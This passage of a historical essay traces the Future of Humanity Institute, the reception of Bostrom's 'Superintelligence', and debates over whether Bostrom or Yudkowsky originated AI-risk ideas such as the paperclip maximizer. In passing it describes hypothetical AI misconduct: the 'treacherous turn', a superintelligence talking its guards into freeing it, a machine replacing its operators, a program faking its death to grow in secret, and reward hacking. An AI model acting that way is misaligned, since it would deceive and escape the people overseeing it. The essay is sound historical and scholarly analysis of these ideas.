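Drexler joined in 2011, according to Sandberg, and stayed until the institute closed. He sometimes disagreed with his colleagues. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as an agent with its own goals, and argued that a large collection of AI services could provide the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the dangers.

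Hanson had a looser connection, as a research associate. In November 2006 FHI started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future, which later became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong grew out of the group blog and was the forum where people in Yudkowsky's circle and their critics later argued about AI safety. FHI therefore helped create a successor to the mailing lists while also producing academic papers.

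Yudkowsky gained a platform at Oxford, though not a job. In 2008 he spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, which James Hughes of the WTA also attended. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2015 Yudkowsky co-wrote a paper with FHI's Stuart Armstrong and two others on "corrigibility", the problem of designing a machine that will let people correct it.

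These four were a small minority of the people who passed through FHI. It had about 40 staff at its largest, just before the pandemic, and most of the people it hired had no history on the Extropians list. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher and one of Bostrom's first choices, came to the subject from work on global poverty. But the Extropians at FHI had been arguing about these questions for years, and Oxford gave them a salary, or at least an affiliation, while they continued.

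### "Academically legible"

Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is neither complete nor unbiased. He writes that in the early years the institute's members felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning that other academics would recognise them as scholarship. They sometimes worked on less relevant topics just to pay the bills. The panels that chose new researchers included faculty members from outside FHI, and candidates had to show that they could produce work the wider academic community would understand.

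The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI worked on it with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a more conventional Oxford centre in the same building. Enhancement was a good first subject because Bostrom cared about it as a transhumanist and bioethicists already debated it. Sandberg recalls that FHI did the work the grant required while protecting some time for the questions it "really" wanted to pursue.

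Some of those questions had long been popular on the mailing lists. In May 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which transhumanists usually called uploading, and the next year Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical "roadmap" for it. By its own count, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. That is a lot for such a small group, and Sandberg concedes that some of it may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance FHI's aims.

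FHI faced the same pressure again when the reinsurance company Amlin gave it £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models. The project was somewhat related to FHI's interests, but Sandberg admits it was not a natural fit. Amlin provided about a fifth of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016.

The institute also toned down how it described itself. In October 2005 it said on its website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Three years later its stated mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to big questions. Sandberg calls this wording "blander".

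AI became central to FHI's academic research only between about 2009 and 2011, though its members had discussed the dangers of AI for years and considered it one of the most worrying risks. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI was winding down its enhancement work by then, partly because the debate over enhancement had settled into fixed positions. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI and gave attendees an early manuscript of the book. One speaker was Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new. FHI then hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

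Bostrom had therefore been telling the Extropians about dangerous machines for more than ten years before AI became a main subject at FHI. This makes it hard to argue that Oxford set out to make AI risk respectable. The university took Martin's money for an institute on the future of humanity. The institute built its early academic reputation largely on human enhancement, and Bostrom could then write about AI from a respectable position.

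### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom begins by comparing possible routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and networks of people and machines. He thinks AI is the most plausible route. Programs have large advantages over brains because people can copy and edit them and give them more memory and processing power.

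He then asks how quickly a machine might pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and describes the process with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Human researchers supply most of the effort until what Bostrom calls the crossover point, when the system begins to supply most of it. From there, each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one, so its intelligence may rise very fast unless recalcitrance rises too. Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise, but he argues that people should take a fast or moderate one seriously. If the rise were fast enough, a single project might get so far ahead of every competitor that it could impose its goals on the world.

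The danger comes from combining this with Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses of 2012. A machine would do what its makers literally asked for, which might be far from what they wanted. In Armstrong's example, an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Much of the rest of the book examines possible safeguards and finds problems with most of them. For example, Bostrom suggested to Khatchadourian that even an "oracle" that only answers questions might contain agent-like processes, which could act on the world to find an answer. He closes the book with broader principles, including developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and, as he had proposed in 2002, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

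Many of these ideas had therefore been circulating for years. Khatchadourian wrote that the book was not meant as a work of "deep originality" and that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia. This is a fair description of the book, but some of those ideas were Bostrom's own, from his time as a doctoral student.

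### How scholars received the book

In the most useful early review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015), a researcher at Arizona State University, called the book "by far the best work on these issues to date". He noted that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly been conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. He thought Bostrom had demolished the view that people could safely keep ignoring the subject.

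Brundage was less sure about the intelligence explosion and cited three people who doubted it for different reasons. Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks with the help of many separate modules. On that view, there is no single place to improve it, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds its progress, which fits poorly with a model in which effort drives growth. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that problems might become so complex that machines would face the same limits as people.

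He also found the later chapters rather abstract. He wrote that it was hard to disagree with slowing down dangerous technologies, but that Bostrom said little about which ones to slow or how.

Brundage was a sympathetic reader, and was later lead author on a report about malicious uses of AI that came out of an FHI workshop. His review appeared in *Futures*, which had published Bostrom's own article on AI in 2003. Khatchadourian reported that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Parfit received the book as an important work. But Bostrom had thanked Singer for discussions in his 2002 paper, and Parfit had been his landlord. Their approval carries some weight, but it does not show that philosophers in general had been persuaded.

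Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and possibly harmful. She thought it was a mistake to treat existential risks such as AI and pandemics separately, when the same institutions and incentives might produce several of them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, however, credited FHI with backing up its fame with serious research.

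AI researchers disagreed mainly about timing. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", but accepted that his field would one day have to face the deep questions Bostrom raised. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it was ridiculous to discuss them so early because AI was "eons away". Progress over the following decade has greatly weakened that objection. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, already sided with Bostrom, and told Khatchadourian that as far as he knew nobody had proved that the problems were not real.

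Opinion had also begun to shift for reasons unrelated to Oxford. Around the time Bostrom started *Superintelligence*, a group of leading AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work, and most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, then produced sudden advances in recognising speech and images, and the book came out while researchers were still surprised by them. In January 2015 a similar meeting in Puerto Rico ended with an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI had also carried an Oxford address, but it reached a far smaller audience than the book.

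### Technologists, governments and money

The technology industry received the book much more warmly. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, and Brundage reported that $1.5 million of this would go to a centre led by Bostrom. FHI also helped evaluate proposals for the grants.

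This success may have had a downside. Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Warning people that a machine could be very powerful can also make them want to build it, and nobody knows how much the book encouraged the companies it was meant to make more careful.

Governments began to invite FHI's researchers to speak. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. Sandberg names eight people from the institute whom the British parliament invited to present their work. Allan Dafoe, who led its research on AI governance, spoke to a subcommittee of the European Parliament. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly. These invitations show that officials regarded FHI's staff as experts,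 but they are much weaker evidence that any government changed its AI policy as a result.

The book also transformed FHI's finances. Open Philanthropy, a foundation influenced by effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, became FHI's most important funder. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what Martin's school had provided in FHI's first six years, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

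FHI used the money partly to bring in young researchers. Several former members later did influential technical work. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, for example, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of a sister institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Ough thinks that without FHI, people would still have invented AI governance, but fewer people would have been trained and the dangers would have been recognised later. That seems about right, although no one can measure the delay.

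Bostrom understood that Oxford's name gave his work respectability. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that serious academics stayed away for fear of being mistaken for them. In a 2018 poem about FHI, he joked that its superheroes' spandex costumes blended in with the scholarly gowns at Oxford, where their unusual habits were "shielded from ridicule".

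### Trouble with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI's place at Oxford depended on a philosophy faculty that measured success differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophers valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An anonymous Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. If this one person's impression is accurate, the people who knew FHI's academic philosophy best were less impressed than Musk, Gates and the United Nations, who saw the Oxford name.

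FHI's staff complained mostly about the university's slowness. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, FHI could not accept a donor's money to expand a successful COVID forecasting project, partly because the project needed to hire outside software engineers. FHI also found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from outside philosophy. In 2021 the AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university to escape these restrictions.

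The faculty also had grievances. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there. The university reproved staff for minor offences such as using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

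Sandberg accepts part of the blame on the institute's behalf. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had become a large one.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The freeze occasionally eased for short periods, but much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent, and by June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size.

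### The 1996 email

Bostrom's time on the Extropians list then caused a crisis. In 1996, in a thread about offensive ways of communicating, he had written that black people were "more stupid" than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* quoted the next passage, in which he denied disliking black people but said they probably had a lower average IQ. He then used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear his sentence. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that he also thought it laudable to get people used to the offensiveness of truth, and warned that anyone who tried might suffer "some personal damage".

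Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, found the email. Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, owes a good deal to Bostrom's work. To forestall Torres, Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology. He wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting" email and that it did not represent his views, then or now. He said he had also apologised within 24 hours of sending it.

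In his apology, Bostrom called unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare deeply unfair, but said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved, and one former member called the apology "insensitive". Torres and other critics treated both the apology and the original email as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism.

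Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. The institute's staff wanted to know how they were affected, but Oxford would discuss that only with the director, Bostrom, who was suspended. In August 2023 the university accepted his apology and told him it did not consider him a racist. He then returned to his duties at FHI, which was close to collapse.

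### Why Oxford closed the institute

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Publicly, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research, and thanked FHI for its contribution. According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had played any part, the university said it had not.

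The dates partly support Oxford's answer. The faculty imposed its freeze in 2020, more than two years before the email became public. The freeze also came well before the late-2022 collapse of the business empire of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major backer of effective altruism whose fraud embarrassed the movement. Neither scandal can have started FHI's decline, though either could have made the faculty less willing to rescue it in 2023. Only the people who made that decision know whether the scandals influenced them.

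The faculty is also unlikely to have objected to the subject itself. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in the same faculty, outlived FHI, and Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy for big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. FHI most likely closed because its constant need for exceptions, which the faculty disliked making, had soured relations over many years. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Ord told his colleagues that FHI's death had been "over-determined".

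## How much of Bostrom's case came from other people?

*Superintelligence* made Bostrom famous, but at least one well-informed reader thought most of its ideas were Yudkowsky's. In a long review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) headed one section "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky" and wrote of the book's big ideas that "every one was articulated at some point previously" by Yudkowsky.

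### Goertzel's claim

Goertzel, the AI researcher who described the Extropians in 2000, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work well. In 2001 he called Yudkowsky's first long treatise on AI safety the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2012 he and Bostrom organised a conference at Oxford.

Goertzel compared Bostrom's book to a 2010 article in which the philosopher David Chalmers took an argument for the singularity that Vinge and Kurzweil had made casually and developed it in the style of analytic philosophy. Goertzel thought Bostrom had done the same for ideas that Yudkowsky had scattered over mailing lists, blog posts and online essays. He did not accuse Bostrom of copying, and he granted that Bostrom had contributed "a lot of detailed ideas" of his own.

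Goertzel gives the best support for the view that Bostrom mainly made other people's ideas respectable, because he thought much of Bostrom's persuasiveness came from that respectability. Yudkowsky's institute had long argued that a powerful AI would probably be indifferent to people and destroy them. Goertzel thought Bostrom made this case more rigorously and soberly than anyone at the institute had, but with no stronger arguments. They showed that such a disaster was possible but not that it was likely. Bostrom's careful hedges nevertheless made readers take seriously a subject that would normally "reek of SF".

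The review is less convincing about who said what first. In his abstract, Goertzel claims only that "nearly all" the core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently", which is much weaker than saying Yudkowsky had them first. He traces Bostrom's argument about self-preservation and resources to Omohundro's 2008 paper, not to Yudkowsky. He also attributes to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky the belief that an AI free to modify itself would probably eventually abandon its original goals. Yudkowsky had said something like this to Bostrom in 1998 and 1999, but Bostrom had argued the opposite, that a machine would protect its fundamental goals.

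Goertzel's main dated example is Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky observed that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen once AIs were doing the research. The first doubling would take two years, but the AIs would then be working twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which point speed would in theory have grown without limit. He calculated a date of 2021 and said he would like to do it sooner.

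The essay shows that Yudkowsky was writing about runaway machine intelligence by the year of Bostrom's first surviving posts, but not that he thought it was dangerous. Goertzel remembers him in those days as "more excited than frightened". Yudkowsky openly acknowledged where the idea came from by quoting Vinge near the start of the essay.

### Ideas that predate both men

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, compiled a history of the subject up to 1993. Posting under the name lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he concluded that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men" but had grown as they passed from one person to another. His examples include:

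- **1863:** The novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and proposed destroying every one of them.
- **1947:** In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, machines with orders to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.
- **1951:** Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities quickly and, at some stage, to take control.
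- **1966:** A writer named Cade argued that any major nation led by a superhuman machine would soon dominate the world, and that the whole planet would end up under "a single supreme central authority".
- **1970:** I. J. Good warned that people could not rely on switching off a superhuman machine. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation.
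- **1977:** In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a computer program acquires the aims of surviving and gathering resources, then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.
- **1982:** Good suggested that people might build a superhuman machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems they needed to solve to make a machine ethical.
- **1988:** Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought a culture without them would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other danger.
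- **1993:** Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine a superintelligence. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

Bostrom later worked on nearly all of these ideas. Cade's supreme authority is close to a singleton, and Moravec's reasoning resembles Bostrom's 2002 argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. Good's 1982 suggestion is closer to the plan that Yudkowsky defended against Bostrom in 1998.

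In 1959, fourteen years before Bostrom was born and twenty before Yudkowsky was, Good had already put several of the main ideas together in about three sentences: runaway self-improvement, human extinction and the need to choose a machine's goals. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, leading either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he said, was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His better-known paper on what he called the "intelligence explosion" followed in 1965. Yudkowsky has never claimed that idea as his own. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens by crediting it to Good.

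In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the implications of such machines, and he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Neither happened, and the Singularity Institute didn't open until 2000, followed by FHI in 2005.

Muehlhauser describes some of these older works in Bostrom's vocabulary, which makes them seem more similar to Bostrom's work than they are. For example, he says Ryan's novel contains a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an AI cooperating while it is weak and striking once it is strong. Ryan imagined one program that behaved like this, whereas Bostrom argued that machines with very different goals would all have a reason to. Good's remarks are closer to Bostrom's argument, but they were asides, and he did not explain how anyone would give a machine the right aim or what would happen if they failed.

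### Extinction as a subject for philosophers

Philosophers were also writing about human extinction before Bostrom. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody, and held that the difference between them was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Goertzel makes the same comparison to explain Bostrom's concern with existential risk, saying that if 1 per cent of humanity survives, it may recover and do everything it might have done before.

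John Leslie published a book on human extinction, *The End of the World*, in 1996. He discussed dangers from computers and nanotechnology as well as nuclear war and disease, set out the Doomsday argument at length, and put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70 per cent. Bostrom knew Leslie's work and had been writing about the Doomsday argument since 1997.

Human extinction was already a respectable concern in philosophy, so neither Bostrom nor the Extropians introduced philosophers to it. Bostrom added the wider category of existential risk, which came largely from his transhumanism.

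### Whether a clever machine would be good

Goertzel's claim is weakest on the question of whether intelligence brings morality. Bostrom told the Extropians in December 1998 that intelligence might not make a mind moral, and that people should therefore choose a superintelligence's values, but Yudkowsky argued against him.

Yudkowsky has since explained what he believed at the time, in a series of posts from 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs an argument from 1997 that creating a superintelligence had to be the right thing to do. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If life has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so for any action:

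expected value = *p* × (value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The last term is the same whatever anyone does, so it can't make one action better than another. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. They had not found that meaning in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they should build something clever enough to find it. Anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody was saying either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine could not be wrong.

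The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky assumed without noticing that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it, and the argument depends on this. He now thinks he was treating "should" as a kind of force that acts on every possible mind. Bostrom had denied this when he separated recognising what is good from being motivated to do it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky changed his position in stages. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he says this began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute and would presumably rather stay alive. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this wish, so Yudkowsky began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it did not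 find one through pure logic. He later decided that his reasons for starting hardly mattered, because he was now trying to describe morality in terms a programmer could use and could no longer leave the hard part to the AI.

In 2001 he still thought of this as a contingency plan. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, from 1996 to 2000 he had planned to get any superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method that looked likely to work. He gave up a 1999 scheme for an open-source AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project but still wanted to start programming as soon as his institute had the money.

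The decisive change came while he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he saw that this imaginary effect, natural selection and human intelligence all steer the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Such a process need not be wise, and it will steer towards whatever goal it has. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

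Yudkowsky reached the view that a superintelligence could pursue any goal about four years after Bostrom had defended a version of it against him. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this change to "late 2002", though he says he is unsure which year some of these events happened in. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003.

There is no good evidence that Bostrom persuaded Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky does not mention Bostrom in any of these posts. He credits Emil Gilliam, who suggested to him in 2002 that his picture of AI was still too human. Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in December 1998 that people should make sure a superintelligence was kind to them "simply because we want to survive", whatever morality turned out to require. The thought that started the process in 2000 resembles this. Yudkowsky may have absorbed the point from Bostrom and forgotten the source,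 or he may have come to it by himself.

### What the Friendly AI writings added

Once Yudkowsky took the problem seriously, he soon worked on it in more detail than Bostrom had. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the treatise that Goertzel praised, is a nearly book-length work on how to design a benevolent machine. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He wrote that any solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would then fail as the AI improved, and that designers should assume nobody could restrain the AI by force.

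He also didn't think the designers could just write down the right values. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly AI in charge of the traffic should find out which side is safer and choose that one. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong. It would need to take into account what the programmers intended as well as what they had said.

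Bostrom had suggested much the same thing to Billy Brown in February 1999, but only in a few sentences. Yudkowsky wrote chapters on how such a system might be built and how it might detect mistakes in its own goals.

In his treatise, Yudkowsky wrote that a sceptic might describe an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing material, exterminating humanity in the process. Bostrom used almost the same story in his 2002 paper on existential risks. The dates do not establish who borrowed from whom, because Yudkowsky launched his text in June 2001, a month after Bostrom had announced his draft, but had circulated earlier versions. Yudkowsky presented the story as an objection that sceptics already made, so it may not have originated with either of them.

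They also drew different lessons from the story. Bostrom offered it as a way the world might end. Yudkowsky wanted to rebut it. He argued that everybody who hears the story can tell that the machine has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement would not behave that way. In the summer of 2001 he was still more hopeful than Bostrom about this kind of mistake.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had become much gloomier. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and that one motivated by a reward button might fill it with ever larger records of its own reward. Bostrom had described the reward problem in January 1997, but he expected such a machine to lose interest in the world, which would be only a nuisance. Yudkowsky saw that the machine might want the rest of the world as raw material. Ten years later, Bostrom's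 *Superintelligence* included a section on "perverse instantiation", in which a machine carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. As Goertzel notes, one of Bostrom's examples is an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into constant grins.

Goertzel also traced one of Bostrom's examples to Yudkowsky. To illustrate how far a superintelligence might surpass us, Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and a mouse, rather than the one between Einstein and the village idiot. Goertzel had heard Yudkowsky use this example in talks for years.

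Bostrom acknowledges some of these sources in *Superintelligence* (2014). He quotes Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion in the opening chapter. He also discusses Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" at length, crediting him by name, when he considers which values to give a machine. Under this proposal, the machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Bostrom had made a similar suggestion in his 2003 paper, but Yudkowsky worked out this kind of idea in more detail and gave it a name.

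### Who thought of the paperclips?

The best-known example in AI risk is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity to get the material. Ough credits it to Bostrom, as most people do, but the attribution has changed on the wiki that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* entry once credited Bostrom with the first description, in 2003. A later version credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the Alignment Forum's revised *paperclip maximizer* entry attributes the first mention to Yudkowsky, on the Extropians list.

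The dated evidence slightly favours Yudkowsky as the source of the paperclip example. On 11 March 2003 he told the Extropians that he would be less disturbed by hostile AIs if he expected them to have any good qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Nobody has found an earlier public use of the example. Bostrom's ethics paper is from a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August that year, and it appeared on his website within days of the conference ending.

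But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, perhaps before March. Yudkowsky also mentioned the example only in passing, without explaining why a machine would want paperclips, so he may have expected his readers to know it already. The two men were in touch. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work in the paper, and on 18 September 2003 he was the guest in a live chat on SL4's channel. Either could have heard the example from the other in an unrecorded conversation.

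Yudkowsky believes the paperclip idea was his. On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018 he said, "As far as I know, it's me." In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message in which he remembered first describing it, probably on the Extropians list or SL4. No one appears to have collected the money. People who have searched the SL4 archive report no mention of paperclips before June 2004, when subscribers already treated the idea as familiar.

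Yudkowsky also says people have misunderstood the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he had in mind a machine whose makers lose control of its goals altogether, so that it ends up with one that looks random to us. The most efficient way to achieve that goal happens to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The wiki's editors therefore renamed the example the "squiggle maximizer". AI safety researchers now distinguish choosing the wrong goal from failing to instil the chosen one, so the two men may have used paperclips for separate purposes. But Yudkowsky did not explain what he had meant until 2018, and his one-line remark of March 2003 is too short to confirm it.

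The idea that a superintelligence could devote itself to something worthless matters more than the word. Bostrom had put that idea to Vinge in September 1998, using park benches as his example instead of paperclips. Yudkowsky later said that in 2001 he still did not know whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was possible. He may well have been the first to write about the paperclips, but Bostrom argued that such a machine could exist before Yudkowsky did.

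### What they have said about credit

Except over the paperclip example, neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky seems to have tried hard to claim priority over the other. One participant in an online discussion of their 1998 argument says Bostrom regularly and explicitly acknowledges how much Yudkowsky's work and their conversations contributed to his thinking about AI safety. This account is second-hand, but it fits Bostrom's citations of Yudkowsky in 2003 and 2014.

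Later work is harder to divide between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They co-wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and when a machine might deserve moral consideration. By then they had been arguing about such questions for more than a decade, and some of the ideas probably belonged to both.

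## Is the choice between "originated" and "legitimized" a false dichotomy?

People who argue about where AI risk ideas came from often confuse the first recorded statement of an idea with its development into a defined concept or full argument, and with its legitimation. Legitimation is the process by which people come to treat an idea as respectable, through academic posts, journals, publishers and institutions. Saying that academic philosophers originated AI risk is a claim about first statements, and perhaps about development, while saying that they legitimized it is a claim about what happened later. Both claims can be true of the same idea, and both are true of some of Bostrom's ideas.

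Bostrom stated his claim that intelligence does not guarantee good motives to the Extropians in 1998, developed it into a full argument between 2003 and 2012, and gained it academic readers by publishing in *Minds and Machines* and then with Oxford University Press. The idea of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, predates the Extropians by almost thirty years. Good stated it in 1959. Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity relies on the same idea, and Goertzel credits the article with making clear that the argument works even though the word "intelligence" is vague. The word may cover many different abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones.

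Chalmers improved the argument and made it more respectable in the same article. Philosophers often legitimize ideas by improving them, so it is a little unfair to use "legitimized" to mean "added nothing".

### Why both answers can be right

The case for calling the choice a false dichotomy is short:

1. The two answers exclude each other only if different people did the originating and the legitimizing, or if one person could not do both.
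2. Bostrom was a trained philosopher and a member of the transhumanist network when he first stated some of these ideas.
3. He later helped to give the same ideas academic standing.

Both answers are therefore correct for those ideas. Bostrom, who was both an academic philosopher and a transhumanist, originated them and then legitimized them.

The two answers need not conflict, because some people were both philosophers and transhumanists, and one of them could have been the first to state an idea. Bostrom belonged to both groups, and so did the more prominent Max More, who was leading the Extropians when he finished a philosophy doctorate at the University of Southern California in 1995, with a dissertation on personal identity that discussed the nature of death.

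This conclusion applies to only some ideas. When Yudkowsky, who never went to university, stated an idea first and Bostrom later discussed it in an academic book, academia legitimized the idea but did not originate it. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example. Leslie's work on human extinction is the opposite case, because he was an established philosopher who did not need transhumanists to suggest the subject.

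The two answers are also not exhaustive, even leaving Bostrom aside. Samuel Butler was a novelist, Good was a statistician and Omohundro was an AI researcher. Calling them all early transhumanists would not save the dichotomy. Bostrom does begin his history of the movement with the ancient human desire for new capacities, and mentions ceremonial burial in his second paragraph. But if "transhumanist" covers everyone who has shared that desire, we learn nothing about the Extropians from the claim that transhumanists had the ideas first.

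### Four objections

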